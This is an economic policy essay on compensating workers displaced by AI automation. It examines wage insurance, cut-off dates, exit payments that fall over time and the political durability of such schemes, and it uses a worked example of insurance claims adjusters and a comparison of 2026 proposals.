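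Most of the extra earnings from wage insurance came from returning to work sooner. Eligible workers' first new jobs paid no less than ineligible workers' did, even though theory predicts that eligible workers would accept lower pay. Hyman and colleagues suggest that this effect was offset because eligible workers had been unemployed for less time, and employers offer less to people who have been unemployed for longer. Wage insurance also did not lead people to change industry more often, although its early supporters had hoped it would.

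It also appears to have cost the public nothing. Shorter unemployment and higher tax receipts saved the government about $10,800 per eligible worker, while the payments and their administration cost about $3,100, based on the researchers' estimate of how many eligible workers would claim. Few forms of help for displaced workers do nearly as well. Hyman and colleagues compare programmes by how much recipients gain for each dollar of net public cost. Most estimates for unemployment benefit fall between 40 cents and a dollar. They put TAA's training at $2.70, based on Hyman's more favourable study.

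The estimates depend heavily on the workers with rejected petitions. Two years after the layoff, earnings among workers with approved petitions were 7.0 points of former pay higher just above the age limit than just below it. Among those with rejected petitions, they were 7.1 points lower. Half of the combined 14-point effect therefore rests on the assumption that, without the insurance, the approved workers would have had the same gap as the rejected ones. But the insurance still pays for itself when the estimate uses only the workers with approved petitions. *Wage Insurance and Labor Market Trajectories* (Hyman, Kovak and colleagues, 2021), an earlier study with a cruder comparison, found only small effects. It compared people aged 50 to 54 with people aged 45 to 49, and because earnings after a layoff fall with age, the older group would have done worse without the insurance.

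It is harder to know whether the results would carry over to a large AI scheme. Fewer than 0.3% of people making new unemployment claims were eligible, and employers generally didn't know which recruits received a top-up. If every displaced adjuster received one, employers would know and could offer lower wages. An employer that would have offered $40,000 could offer $36,000, and the adjuster would still take home $48,000 instead of $50,000. The employer would save $4,000, half of it at public expense, and other applicants might be offered lower wages too. The finding also applies to people around 50. Those at 45 have longer to benefit from a new trade, so the insurance might influence them differently.

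Restrictive rules can also make wage insurance less effective. Hyman and colleagues describe a Canadian experiment that covered 75% of lost pay for two years but required workers to find a full-time job within 26 weeks. Few managed that, and the effects were modest. A German scheme for people over 50 covered half of the lost pay in the first year and 30% in the second, but workers had to apply before they started the new job. Telling workers about the scheme raised awareness much more than claims. In the American programme, more than 40% of eligible workers who found a job took more than 26 weeks to find one, so the Canadian deadline would have excluded many of the people who most needed help.

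Wage insurance gives an incumbent less reason to stay than a lump sum does. If she has an even chance of being laid off and then taking the $40,000 job, waiting is worth $10,000 to her instead of $15,000. If she can easily find work at her old pay, waiting is worth nothing. But the insurance still partly protects late entrants. A newcomer with a 40% chance of ending up in the $40,000 job has an expected payment of $8,000, two-thirds of what she could expect from the lump sum.

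For some newcomers, wage insurance would cover a wage they never expected to keep. Suppose a woman leaves a safe job at $45,000 to become an adjuster at $60,000, knowing that the work may not last. A year later software replaces her, and she finds a job at $40,000. She earns $5,000 a year less than if she had never moved, but the scheme counts her loss as $20,000 and pays her half of that, $10,000 a year. The more employers have to raise wages because people fear for an occupation's future, the more the insurance pays those who take the risk.

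The remedy is to multiply the payment by the share earned under the service formula. An adjuster who started after the cut-off date would then get nothing, one with four years before it would get $4,000 a year, and one with ten would get the full $10,000. The insurance would still give incumbents its full incentive to return to work.

### How much of the loss to cover

A wage top-up of 100% would give the adjuster $60,000 whatever job she took. She would have no reason to prefer a job paying $50,000 to an easier one paying $30,000, and employers would have a strong incentive to offer the lower wage. At 50%, each $1,000 drop in wages would cost her $500, so she would still have a reason to seek higher pay.

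Full compensation draws people into a threatened occupation, as the earlier arithmetic showed, but not if it covers only service before a past date. Once a scheme has such a date, the remaining reasons for partial cover are to keep displaced workers looking for jobs, to avoid encouraging incumbents to wait, and to limit spending. A government could then reasonably cover more of the loss than it would without the date.

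Most schemes also limit the total payment, and different kinds of limit affect people very differently. TAA's wage insurance stopped at $10,000 over two years and excluded anyone whose new job paid more than $50,000. Only 15% of recipients reached the $10,000 limit, because most had modest pay. Office workers displaced by AI may reach it more often. The table compares TAA's rule with one that has no total limit but counts old pay only up to $80,000.

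| Old and new pay | Pay lost in two years | Half the gap, no limit | $10,000 limit | Old pay counted up to $80,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $40,000 to $30,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
| $60,000 to $40,000 | $40,000 | $20,000 | $10,000 | $20,000 |
| $120,000 to $50,000 | $140,000 | $70,000 | $10,000 | $30,000 |

The $10,000 limit covers half of the clerk's loss, a quarter of the adjuster's and 7% of the highest earner's. That may be fair, since better-paid people usually have more savings, and the limit makes the cost of each claim easy to predict. But it weakens the incentive to find work quickly, which wage insurance depends on. The adjuster reaches the limit after one year in her new job, so she can start that job a year after the layoff, when 18 months of cover remain, and still collect the full $10,000. Capping the old salary used to calculate the payment would also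 limit the cost of high earners' claims, while still giving the adjuster a reason to return to work sooner.

The exclusion of jobs paying more than $50,000 is a worse rule. Someone whose pay had fallen from $70,000 would have received $10,000 in total for taking a job at $50,000 and nothing for one at $50,001. Hyman and colleagues looked for a cluster of people earning just below the limit and found none, perhaps because many had never heard of the rule. Shrinking the payment gradually as the new wage rises would be safer in a well-publicised scheme.

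Generous payments may also lead firms to lay off workers they would otherwise have kept, because the firms know those workers will receive public money. Hyman considered this likely enough to exclude workers who lost their jobs at a plant after its petition was approved. *The AI Layoff Trap* (2026) suggests the opposite effect. In its model, firms automate more than is good for the economy as a whole, and the excess shrinks as displaced workers recover more of their lost income through new jobs, retraining or wage insurance. Both could be right, since the first argument concerns a single employer's decision and the second concerns the whole economy. Nobody has measured either effect for AI, but the risk of extra layoffs is a reason to make employers pay part of each claim.

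The government also has to decide what counts as the loss. The simplest measure is the gap between the last wage and the next one, but the last wage may include an obsolescence rent. If that rent had raised the adjuster's pay to $66,500, insurance covering half the gap would pay her $13,250 a year instead of $10,000.

A better starting point is her pay on the cut-off date, adjusted for inflation. This excludes later risk premiums, as well as skills and promotions she gained after everyone knew of the danger. An adjuster who earned $48,000 on that date, $60,000 when software replaced her, and $40,000 in her next job would have an insured loss of $8,000 a year, not $20,000. The rule also limits the insured loss of the woman who left the $45,000 job to $5,000. Tax and payroll records make the rule easy to check. Since pay usually rises with experience, the rule already gives some weight to length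 of service, so a scheme that uses it should require fewer years for a full claim.

A stricter approach pays only for skills people built up before the threat. One way to estimate their value is to compare what an experienced adjuster and a beginner earned on the cut-off date. If the ten-year adjuster earned $60,000 and a beginner earned $45,000, her experience was worth $15,000 a year. Of the $20,000 she loses by moving to the $40,000 job, the scheme would insure $15,000 and leave the other $5,000 to ordinary unemployment and retraining programmes. A late entrant would have no insured skills and so would get nothing, even without a service formula.

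Basing the payment on how much more a worker earned than a beginner fits the argument that society owes something to people who trained in good faith. It fits the insurance argument less well, since a fall in pay makes the rent equally hard to cover whatever caused it. Pay is also a poor measure of skill. Experienced workers may earn more because a union negotiated seniority pay, and a beginner who has just spent two years and several thousand dollars on a qualification would appear to have lost nothing. For most occupations, pay on the cut-off date is a more practical measure, with a separate refund of recent training costs for beginners.

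Even a generous payment replaces only a small part of a lasting loss. Two years of wage insurance would give the 45-year-old $20,000, or 7% of the $272,000 she loses if her pay never recovers. The $30,000 lump sum would replace 11%. The sooner she returns to work and the faster her new wage grows, the less this shortfall matters. This is another reason to judge a payment by its effect on the next job as well as by its size.

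### Paying people to leave for good

A payment for leaving the occupation reduces incumbents' incentive to wait for a layoff. Suppose an adjuster who still has her job can collect $15,000 from the government if she moves to other work now. If she stays and has an even chance of being laid off and receiving $30,000, her expected payment is also $15,000, so compensation gives her no reason to turn down an outside offer. The other forms in the table don't do this because they all require a layoff first.

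The drawback of paying workers who resign is that some would have left anyway. If 150 of 1,000 adjusters would have moved to other occupations in a given year without the payment, the government would spend $2.25 million on them without changing their decisions. A strict cut-off date for entry is also essential. Without one, a newcomer could take the job, resign a month later and collect the payment without being laid off.

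To keep people from collecting twice, the government can deduct earlier payments from any new claim. This is cheaper than making recipients promise never to return to the occupation, as some designers would want. Preventing double payment would be the main reason for such a ban, since a returning adjuster does little of the harm that a returning fishing boat does.

A lifetime ban would also be a bad bargain for anyone it affected. Suppose another insurer offers the 45-year-old $55,000 as an adjuster. Taking the $40,000 job instead would cost her $15,000 a year, so a $30,000 payment is worth accepting only if she expects the adjuster job to last less than two years. If it lasted until she was 65, the ban would cost her about $204,000 in present value. Most of those who accepted would be people who were leaving anyway, and there seem to be many of them. Among the displaced workers just under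 50 whom Hyman and colleagues studied, 63% of those who found work had changed industry within three years and 69% within four, without being paid to.

Officials can easily enforce a rule against returning to the same employer because employers report each worker's pay to the state every quarter. Under Trade Adjustment Assistance, workers who went back to the firm that had laid them off could not receive wage insurance. Without this rule, an insurance company could dismiss a claims adjuster earning $60,000 and rehire her at $40,000, and wage insurance would raise her income to $50,000. The company would save $20,000 a year, half of which the public would pay for. A company could try to evade the rule by rehiring through a subsidiary or contractor, so the rule should also cover related companies and outsourced work at the same site.

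A ban on an occupation is much harder to enforce in office work. The quarterly reports identify the employer but usually not what the worker does there. An insurer that wanted an experienced adjuster could call her a "customer resolution specialist", or hire her to check the claims its software had handled. Officials would have to read job descriptions and interview managers to decide whether this was still claims work, and the answer might change as the software improved.

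A ban on working for any insurer would be easier to check, since officials can match employers to industries. But it would keep a claims handler out of underwriting or fraud investigation, where her knowledge is still useful, and it wouldn't stop her from handling claims for a hospital or a car rental company. Where the work requires a licence, she could surrender it in exchange for the payment, and the licensing office could refuse to issue another for a fixed period. This is the nearest equivalent to scrapping a boat, but many office jobs don't require a licence.

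For unlicensed work, a temporary condition against returning to the occupation is more realistic than a permanent one. The scheme could pay a claims adjuster in stages over two years and stop if she went back to claims work. She would lose the remaining instalments but would not have to repay money she had already spent. The scheme could rely on a signed declaration and occasional checks with her employer. Some people would cheat, but none could gain more than the remaining instalments, which are too small to justify investigating every office worker who changes job title.

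## Timing the payments and ending the scheme

Paying adjusters to leave early offsets their reason to wait for a layoff, but only if the offer gets worse with time. Otherwise they will put off the decision.

Suppose an adjuster has a 50% chance of being laid off this year, and will leave at the end of the year if she still has her job. The table shows what she collects if she leaves now and what she can expect to collect if she waits.

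| What the government offers | Leaves now | Waits a year, on average | Gain from waiting |
|---|---|---|---|
| $30,000 after a layoff | $0 | $15,000 | $15,000 |
| The same, plus $15,000 for leaving this year only | $15,000 | $15,000 | $0 |
| The same, plus $15,000 for leaving in any year | $15,000 | $22,500 | $7,500 |
| $30,000 for leaving or a layoff, falling by $6,000 a year | $30,000 | $24,000 | −$6,000 |

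If the $15,000 offer is still open next year, she can wait for the $30,000 and take the $15,000 if she doesn't get it. Under the last scheme, the government pays the same whether she resigns or loses her job, so the chance of a layoff no longer matters to her. Waiting costs her $6,000, so she stays only if her present job is worth over $6,000 more to her than the alternative.

Someone who could earn $57,000 elsewhere would therefore leave at once. The 45-year-old whose best offer is $40,000 would stay, because another year as an adjuster is worth $20,000 more to her. People respond to the size of the yearly cut, while the starting payment mostly determines what the government spends on people who would have left anyway. Starting at $15,000 and cutting $3,000 a year would halve the bill but persuade fewer people to leave.

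The last workers to leave get the least, though they often have the worst alternatives. An insurance adjuster laid off in the fifth year would collect $6,000, compared with $30,000 for the same loss in the first. A $15,000 minimum for laid-off workers would help them, but it would restore some of the incentive to wait.

### South Korea's payments to dog farmers

South Korea is using payments that fall over time to close its dog meat trade. In January 2024 its parliament voted to ban breeding, slaughtering and selling dogs for meat from 7 February 2027. That September the agriculture ministry published a plan that pays farmers more if they close sooner, according to Asia Business Daily's *Ministry of Agriculture, Food and Rural Affairs Announces 'Basic Plan'*. The rates run from 600,000 won ($450) a dog down to 225,000 won ($170), according to ABC News' *South Korea sets a compensation plan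 for dog meat farmers*. Farms that closed between August 2024 and February 2025 got the top rate, which then fell period by period to the lowest, as 蕃新聞's *南韓狗肉禁令倒數 87%養殖場關閉 97%狗被賣出而非獲救* (2026) reports. A farm with 300 dogs would have received about $135,000 at the top rate and would receive about $51,000 at the lowest.

The scheme also guards against late entry. Only businesses that filed a closure plan by 5 August 2024 could get support, according to the animal charity Humane Society International. The payment depends on the average number of dogs a farmer reported over the year. *Korea allocates $41 million budget to end dog meat consumption next year* (The Korea Times, 2024) reports that, while designing the payment, the ministry considered a standard of 1.2 dogs per square metre, which would have stopped farmers from gaining by crowding in more animals. Officials can immediately shut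 any farm that adds dogs or fails to separate males from females, according to Ko's *87% of dog meat farms closed ahead of February ban* (2026). Local governments release the money only after checking that no dogs remain and that the owner has dismantled the buildings.

After the first six months, the ministry expected about 938 of the 1,537 farms to close by the end of 2025, according to Asia Business Daily's *40% of Dog Breeding Farms Closed*. By then, 1,204 had closed.

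| Date | Farms closed so far | Share of all farms | Closed since the previous date |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | 623 | 40% | 623 |
| August 2025 | 1,072 | 70% | 449 |
| 21 December 2025 | 1,204 | 78% | 132 |
| May 2026 | 1,265 | 82% | 61 |
| 21 September 2026 | 1,339 | 87% | 74 |

*Nearly 80% of South Korea's dog meat farms shut* (No, 2025) reports that more than half of the farms that had planned to close in 2026 or 2027 closed early. If their owners filed those plans by the August deadline, they did so before the ministry published the payment rates, so the money may well have persuaded them to close sooner. Officials also credit public support for the ban and encouragement from local governments. The falling rate probably helped, but nobody can say by how much, because there is no similar group of farmers who faced the ban with a flat payment.

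In mid-2025 so many farmers sold their dogs at once that the price fell to between 50,000 and 80,000 won a dog, 蕃新聞 reports. By July 2026, with most farms gone, the wholesale price of dog meat had risen from 20,000–30,000 won a kilo to more than 80,000. If a dog yields 10 kilos of meat, the rise is worth at least 500,000 won a dog, more than the 375,000 won by which the payment falls over the whole scheme. Wholesalers may have kept much of the increase, but some farmers who waited probably did better than those who took the top rate.

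Adjusters could run into both effects. If several hundred in one city resign in December to avoid a payment cut in January, they will compete for the same vacancies, while the few who stay will become scarce and may get a pay rise. Cutting the payment by $500 a month would spread the departures better than cutting it by $6,000 once a year. Scarcity is harder to deal with, because a government can't know in advance how much pay will rise for those who stay.

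### Leaving too early, and leaving all at once

South Korea's government could choose when the trade would end, but nobody can set such a date for an occupation threatened by AI. A payment for early exit may therefore lead workers to leave years before the software can do their work.

How much harm that does depends on who leaves. Take the adjuster who could earn $57,000 elsewhere, and assume that pay reflects the value of the work. Moving early costs the country $3,000 a year until the software arrives. If a layoff would have put her out of work for six months, moving early also avoids losing $28,500 of work, so it is worthwhile if the software arrives within about nine years. For the 45-year-old with the $40,000 offer, moving early costs $20,000 a year and avoids losing only $20,000 of work over the same six months, so it is a mistake if the software is more than a year away.

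One argument for small yearly cuts to the payment is that they persuade only people who would lose little by leaving. A cut of $20,000 a year would persuade the 45-year-old to leave too. Even small cuts would do damage in an occupation that never shrinks. If a government had paid radiologists to retrain when the warnings about their work began, hospitals would be short of them now. Early departures may also raise pay for those who remain, leading employers to adopt the software sooner. The payment is safest where an employer has already announced the date it will close a department.

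Someone who leaves early also gets out of the way of other displaced workers, which could matter a good deal if AI arrives quickly. The economist Levy Yeyati (2026), in *Too fast to adjust*, modelled an economy in which AI eventually takes over 35% of the work. He kept that total fixed and varied only the speed. Displaced workers join a queue for retraining and new jobs, and the number who get through it each year is

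M = Z × (1 − e^(−ρU/Z))

Z is the most people the system can handle in a year, U is the number in the queue, and ρ is the rate at which people would get through if there were no queue. Levy Yeyati sets ρ at 1.26 a year from American training records, so getting through without a queue would take about nine and a half months on average. If the queue grows to a full year's capacity and stays there, the average wait rises to about 17 months, and at three years' capacity it is about three years.

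People in the queue can give up and leave the labour force, for example by claiming disability insurance or retiring. A longer queue makes a future job worth less to them today, and jobs also pay less when many retrained workers arrive together. In the slower version, AI takes 14.6 years to go from 10% to 90% of its eventual use, and 8.0% of displaced workers leave the labour force for good. In the faster version, it takes 4.4 years, and 26.0% leave. At its peak, the faster version displaces 8.75% of the workforce in a year, but the system can handle only 2.6%.

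The 26% isn't a forecast, because Levy Yeyati had no measurement of how many people the system can handle and set capacity equal to the peak flow of displaced workers in the slower version. He also chose the model's parameters so that the slower version would match a benchmark from a 2024 survey of displaced workers. With half the capacity, the shares leaving are 24.4% and 45.3%. The finding that the same number of job losses does more damage when they come together is more certain, because it would hold for any system that can't expand quickly.

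Levy Yeyati also estimated that one more displaced worker at the peak of the slower version costs other people in the queue 1.29 years of average earnings, mostly because they wait longer or give up. A worker displaced five years later costs them 0.46 years. If average earnings are $60,000, delaying one displacement from the peak by five years therefore saves other workers about $50,000. A worker who retrains well before the peak should save them a similar amount, since she has a new job before the queue forms, although Levy Yeyati doesn't report that case. Doubling capacity cuts the cost at the peak from 1.29 years to 0.31, so paying for training places in advance could help as much as paying people to move.

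Earlier evidence showed that income support after displacement lengthens unemployment somewhat, but this may be acceptable when the alternative is leaving the labour force. Levy Yeyati uses American data from 2007 to 2011 on people who had been out of work for at least 26 weeks, about 9.3% of whom left the labour force each month. Ten more weeks of possible benefit lowered that rate by about half a percentage point, and research on the same period found little effect on how fast people found jobs. Support after a layoff should therefore last longer when the queue for training places is long, which a scheme could measure by recent claimants' waiting times.

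### Why people don't believe in a last payment

A falling payment eventually reaches its lowest rate or stops, and the people still in the occupation will ask for more. If they expect to get it, they have a reason to stay. Dixit and Londregan (1995), in *Redistributive Politics and Economic Efficiency*, traced this problem to the way politicians hand out money. The example below illustrates their argument with invented figures.

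1. Software does part of the adjusters' work, and their pay falls to $40,000. An adjuster who moved could earn $50,000, after allowing for the cost of moving, so the country gains if she goes.
2. She has a reason to go only if staying really does leave her with $40,000. Efficient adjustment therefore requires that the government does not make up the pay of those who stay.
3. Markets reward people for what they produce. Politicians reward them for other things, such as being undecided voters in a close district.
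4. If adjusters are politically useful in this way, the government of the day will want to top up their pay, say by $15,000. Those who stayed then have $55,000.
5. The government could promise beforehand not to do this. But once the adjusters have stayed, the top-up still wins votes, so the promise is one its maker will want to break.
6. The adjusters can see this coming, so they stay.

*Protection as a Commitment Problem* (Davis, 2019) gives the example of voters in a flood-prone area that decides elections. They may choose not to move because they would lose the money that comes with living there.

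The adjuster might stay even if she isn't sure of a rescue. If she thinks it will come with probability q, staying is worth $40,000 + q × $15,000, which beats $50,000 whenever q is above two-thirds. If she expects a rescue of $30,000, q only has to be above one-third. A government can therefore change her mind by making a second payment look unlikely or small, without ruling it out.

The argument applies only to workers whom politicians want to please. Adjusters work for many insurers in many districts, so they may have less political influence than miners in one valley or fishers in one port. Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud (2007), in *Entry and Asymmetric Lobbying*, point out that the real wages of unskilled American workers fell substantially in the 1980s, yet only a small share of them got government support. Well-organised groups, including clothing workers, did best.

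Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud wanted to explain why shrinking industries so often win more help than growing ones. Suppose a workshop costs $1 million to build, and investors want a return of 10%, or $100,000 a year. In a declining industry, the existing workshops earn $40,000. If their owners lobby for a subsidy that raises this to $90,000, it is still not worth building a new workshop, so the owners keep the full $50,000. In a growing industry, where workshops already earn $100,000, the same subsidy attracts new ones until profits fall back to that level. The existing owners gain nothing lasting from lobbying, so they do less of it.

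Baldwin and Robert-Nicoud review many studies that find declining industries get more trade protection. The evidence for their own explanation is weaker. They cite unfinished work on American data in which falling demand was associated with more spending on lobbying only where investments were hard to recover, and only in some versions of the estimate.

The time and money needed for training can protect workers from newcomers, as the expense of a workshop protects its owner. An adjuster who learned the job in a month has little of this protection, and newcomers would share any limited pot of support. A cut-off date protects her by legally excluding newcomers, which leaves the whole benefit to incumbents. The date solves the problem of late entry, but it may therefore give incumbents more reason to lobby for a second round of payments.

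Incumbents may also have a reason to let newcomers in. In *Inefficient Redistribution*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2001) assume that governments can't bind their successors and that a group's influence usually grows with its size. In their model, farmers can receive public money in two forms. One goes only to people who already farm, much like a payment with a past cut-off date. The other, a price subsidy, goes to anyone who farms, including newcomers who would produce more in manufacturing. Farmers would rather not share, but if their numbers fall too far, they lose the power to win future payments.

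Suppose 700 adjusters remain and they need 850 to influence an election. If they succeed, each will get $10,000 in the next round. Paying 150 newcomers $5,000 each to join would cost the 700 about $1,070 apiece, much less than they would gain. Acemoglu and Robinson find that a group favors sharing payments with newcomers when its power is in doubt. A group with no influence gets nothing, whether or not payments are open to newcomers, and a group that is certain to keep its influence prefers payments it needn't share. Declining occupations are often between these two cases.

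They give the example of a French law of January 1995 that aimed to establish 15,000 young farmers a year, passed after farmers protested cuts to European support. They admit that groups could grow because they are influential, rather than gain influence because they are large. Still, a government that sets a cut-off date may face a campaign from incumbents for a later one, even though newcomers would share the money.

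Davis describes the opposite problem. Workers who accept compensation and leave scatter across other industries, where they are too few to defend the payments they were promised, so a government can cut those payments with little political risk. Something like this happened to American workers displaced by trade when Congress cut their allowance in 1981. If adjusters expect the same, they will discount any money due years after they leave, and may prefer to stay and fight the software. So adjusters should get the money for leaving at once or within a couple of years.

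Each round of support also affects the next. In *The Political Economy of Declining Industries* (Brainard and Verdier, 1993), firms that adjust to a trade shock have less reason to lobby for protection later. Protection reduces adjustment, so it leads to more protection in the future, and the industry shrinks ever more slowly without fully adjusting. By this reasoning, paying people to leave makes a further rescue less likely, because fewer people remain to ask for one, while paying them to stay makes it more likely.

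### Making the end believable

A statutory end date is the simplest way to end a scheme, but its record is mixed. Germany met its 2018 deadline for closing the coal mines. Miners had eleven years to reach the age for early retirement, so few people were left at the end with a reason to resist. Canada's cod programmes did worse, because the government launched a longer one when the fish didn't return. South Korea's date hasn't arrived yet, but it has an unusual advantage because anyone who goes on slaughtering dogs for meat after February 2027 risks up to three years in prison. Governments are unlikely to back an AI scheme in the same way by outlawing work such as handling insurance claims.

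It helps if the scheme expires unless lawmakers renew it. Acemoglu and Robinson note that American appropriations expire after two years, while a tariff lasts until somebody repeals it. Congress ended Trade Adjustment Assistance by not renewing it, and workers in groups already certified kept their benefits, which is close to the ending a designer would want. But Congress had renewed the programme in 2015, so an expiry date makes a scheme easier to end without guaranteeing that it will.

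A fund of fixed size limits the cost of one round, as a fixed budget did for boats. It also gives incumbents a reason to defend the cut-off date, since every newcomer would reduce their share. But it doesn't settle what happens when the money runs short. When far more cod workers qualified than Canada had planned for, the government protected their income support by cutting help finding other work, the part of the programme most likely to reduce the number of claimants. A scheme with a fixed budget should therefore hold the money for training and job search in a separate account that officials can't use for cash payments.

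Who pays into the fund may matter more than its size. The Alaskan crab fishermen who are repaying the cost of their buyout have a reason to object to a second one. Insurers paying into a fund for adjusters would have the same reason to object, and they are better organised than taxpayers.

Giving decisions to an independent administrator works only as long as politicians leave them there. Acemoglu and Robinson say that central banks and regulatory commissions ease the problem of broken promises, but that constitutions seldom limit taxes and subsidies. In the early years of Trade Adjustment Assistance, Congress moved decisions from the independent Tariff Commission to the Labor Department after the commission proved too strict. The department's approval rate collapsed in 1981 even though the legal test had not changed, so its decisions seem to have depended on the politics of the time.

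Courts have done better at holding officials to a rule. The cut-off date for whiting boats lasted partly because the fisheries service had to give its reasons to judges. Legislators creating a scheme for displaced workers could write the reason for its cut-off date into the law. They could still change the date, but only openly, and an official under pressure from a local employer could not change it.

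The last device is a permanent rule that covers every displaced worker, in place of one-off rescues. No one has to defend an end date, and adjusters gain nothing by staying a separate group. Acemoglu and Robinson cite the sociologist Gøsta Esping-Andersen's argument that universal welfare states keep the support of the coalitions that created them, while means-tested benefits divide workers. A worker who leaves claims work for nursing is still covered and so has a reason to defend the rule, which answers Davis's worry about people who scatter.

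But permanent rules haven't prevented special schemes. The United States already had unemployment insurance when it created Trade Adjustment Assistance, and Canada had it when the cod fishery closed. Both governments added extra help for a group with a strong claim on their attention. General benefits that replace little of a worker's pay leave a large gap for such schemes to fill.

A permanent rule can still weaken the case for staying by making moving more attractive. Suppose wage insurance is permanently available to all displaced workers, covers half of any loss of pay, and also accepts people who resign from a listed occupation. The adjuster who once earned $60,000 and moves to the $50,000 job then receives another $5,000 a year, or $55,000 in total. She would have the same amount if she stayed and the $15,000 rescue were certain. While the insurance lasts, any doubt about the rescue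 is therefore enough to make her move, and the government no longer has to convince her that it will never pay again. When her insurance runs out, usually after two years, she faces the same comparison as she did without it, but she has already left.

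## A worked scheme, and how the proposals of 2026 compare

Suppose a government wants to compensate a country's claims adjusters for losing their work to software. All the figures are invented. On the day of the announcement, 100,000 people work as adjusters, and another 10,000 join each year. Three years later, software replaces them all. For simplicity, nobody leaves before then. Each person loses $40,000, the amount the 45-year-old adjuster would lose over two years in a job paying $40,000 instead of $60,000.

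The government puts adjusters on a list, so no one has to prove that AI took their job. It pays only people who were adjusters on the day before the announcement and requires eight years of service for a full claim. If incumbents' service ranges evenly from zero to twenty years, adjusters recover 80% of their loss on average. Because no one can join later, the scheme ends once it has paid all 100,000.

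The table compares this scheme with one that pays everyone who loses a job.

| Who gets paid | Effect of the promise on entry | People paid | Total cost | Paid to late entrants |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone displaced | None | 130,000 | $5.20 billion | $1.20 billion |
| Everyone displaced | Up 10% | 133,000 | $5.32 billion | $1.32 billion |
| Everyone displaced | Up 30% | 139,000 | $5.56 billion | $1.56 billion |
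| Everyone displaced | Doubles | 160,000 | $6.40 billion | $2.40 billion |
| Everyone displaced | Quadruples | 220,000 | $8.80 billion | $4.80 billion |
| Incumbents, by service | Any | 100,000 | $3.20 billion | $0 |

If the promise raises entry by 10%, late entrants collect $1.32 billion, but $1.2 billion of that (91%) goes to 30,000 people who would have become adjusters anyway. If it raises entry by 30%, their share is still 77%. So for each person it deters, the cut-off date denies payment to three to ten people who would have entered anyway. A government that sets the date is mostly deciding whether people who took a known risk deserve compensation, and calling the whole $1.32 billion the cost of speculation would mislead the public.

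The cut-off date accounts for $1.2 billion of the $2 billion gap between the first and last rows. The other $800 million comes from the 40% of incumbents with less than eight years' service.

### How the answer changes

A rise in entry of 10% or 30% is plausible if newcomers are unsure whether the software will displace them. Someone who joins on the first day and sees a 40% chance of displacement after three years can expect an average of $16,000 in compensation, or about $5,300 a year. That is 9% of a $60,000 salary. Entry would rise by 10% if each 1% of extra pay attracted about 1.1% more recruits, and by 30% if it attracted 3.4% more. Someone who joins six months before the software arrives, knowing it is coming, has a stronger incentive because they can collect $40,000 on top of $30,000 in wages.

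If the promise of compensation doubles entry, half of the money paid to late entrants goes to people who would not otherwise have entered. If entry quadruples, the share rises to three-quarters, and late entrants outnumber incumbents. In that case, the cut-off date is the main control on the budget, and it also keeps 90,000 people out of an occupation that is about to disappear.

Late entry on that scale would require insurers to hire 40,000 adjusters a year, which is hard to imagine while they are automating. It could happen in occupations that people can enter without an employer's agreement, for example if freelancers only had to register. A designer should therefore find out how people enter the occupation before guessing how strongly they will respond to compensation.

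Suppose, contrary to the earlier assumption, that 10,000 incumbents would have left for other work during the three years, and that the promise of compensation persuades half of them to stay. The scheme then pays 95,000 people instead of 90,000, at an average of $32,000 each, which adds $160 million to its cost. The cut-off date does not prevent this increase, which is larger than the $120 million that a 10% rise in entry adds to the cost of a scheme that pays everyone.

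The government could spend the same $160 million on letting adjusters keep half their claim if they resign. If they think there is a 50% chance of a layoff, half a claim removes their reason to wait, and the original 10,000 leave with $16,000 each. The total is $3.04 billion either way, but under the second rule 5,000 more people are already in other jobs when the software arrives.

Wage insurance that covers half the pay gap for two years would cut the scheme's cost further. Each adjuster with a full claim could get up to $20,000, so the bill would be at most $1.6 billion.

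Charging insurers for the whole scheme would be difficult. The adjusters' combined pay is $6 billion a year, and raising $3.2 billion over three years would take a levy of about 18% on their wages. A levy that high would give insurers another reason to automate early, so the money would have to come from a wider base.

### Wage insurance in the 2026 proposals

American proposals from 2026 rarely go into this much detail. Brookings' *Getting to all-of-the-above* (2026) describes them as "a soup, not a plan" and sorts possible responses into four kinds. Brakes slow automation, steers influence what workers and employers choose, buffers such as compensation strengthen the safety net, and shifts change the role of paid work or who owns the wealth that AI creates.

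The proposals are easier to compare using one example of a late entrant. She is 52, becomes an adjuster a year after the announcement, earns $60,000, and loses the job two years later. Her next job pays $40,000, and the worked scheme gives her no compensation.

*AI Disruption Plan* (Horwitz and Moller, 2026), a memo for the think tank Third Way, proposes temporary federal payments to replace part of the lost wages of people "over a certain age" who have to take a lower-paid job because of AI. It doesn't specify the age, the share of lost wages, the maximum payment or the duration, and it doesn't mention late entry. Under the rules of the lapsed Trade Adjustment Assistance programme, the 52-year-old would get $10,000 over two years.

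An age limit is a poor substitute for a cut-off date because it excludes young newcomers, who already have the strongest reason to avoid a threatened occupation, but admits older ones. Among the teamsters, older men were the group whose entry rose as the trade neared its end. If the government sets the limit at 50, as before, it will also exclude the 45-year-old adjuster with a long record. Multiplying the payment by the service share would fix the problem of older newcomers, but the adjuster would still get nothing.

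Horwitz and Moller are more specific about funding. They would tax capital gains and dividends more like wages, with a separate standard deduction ($31,500 for a married couple) so that most households with modest investments would owe little or nothing. They estimate this could raise about $40 billion a year. The worked scheme would use 8% of one year's revenue, but that revenue would also have to fund a national minimum unemployment benefit, apprenticeships and AI teaching in schools.

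Anthropic also proposes wage insurance, as part of a framework with three levels of response that depend mainly on the unemployment rate:

- At about 5%, the government would offer capped, temporary wage insurance, fund training linked to particular employers, and give tax credits to firms that move workers into substantially different roles.
- At about 10%, it would extend unemployment insurance automatically and in the same way in every state. It would add monthly payments for displaced workers who had used up their benefits, and for new entrants to the labour market who could not find a job after a documented search.
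- Above historical peaks, it would lengthen unemployment insurance further, raise the caps on wage insurance and pay it for longer, and open the monthly payments to more people. Unemployment benefits would move towards a common floor instead of following people's old wages. Anthropic expects to phase out some of the measures from the first two levels at this point.

Anthropic doesn't give the size or duration of the wage insurance. It also sets no cut-off date, so the 52-year-old would presumably qualify. But other parts of the proposal limit the incentive for late entry. The second and third levels depend on the national unemployment rate, which nobody can raise by changing occupation, so they don't reward people for entering a threatened occupation. The common floor would pay the same to someone who had earned a risk premium as to someone who had not.

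The investment accounts would go first to young people entering the workforce and to people already working in the most exposed occupations. This could in principle attract people to those occupations, but only weakly, because every working-age adult would eventually get an account. Holders could also spend the money on retraining or moving before they lost a job, so they would gain nothing by waiting for a layoff.

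A national trigger misses the case in the worked scheme. The loss of 100,000 jobs would raise American unemployment by less than a tenth of a percentage point, so the adjusters would get only the first level of help, even if their occupation had collapsed completely.

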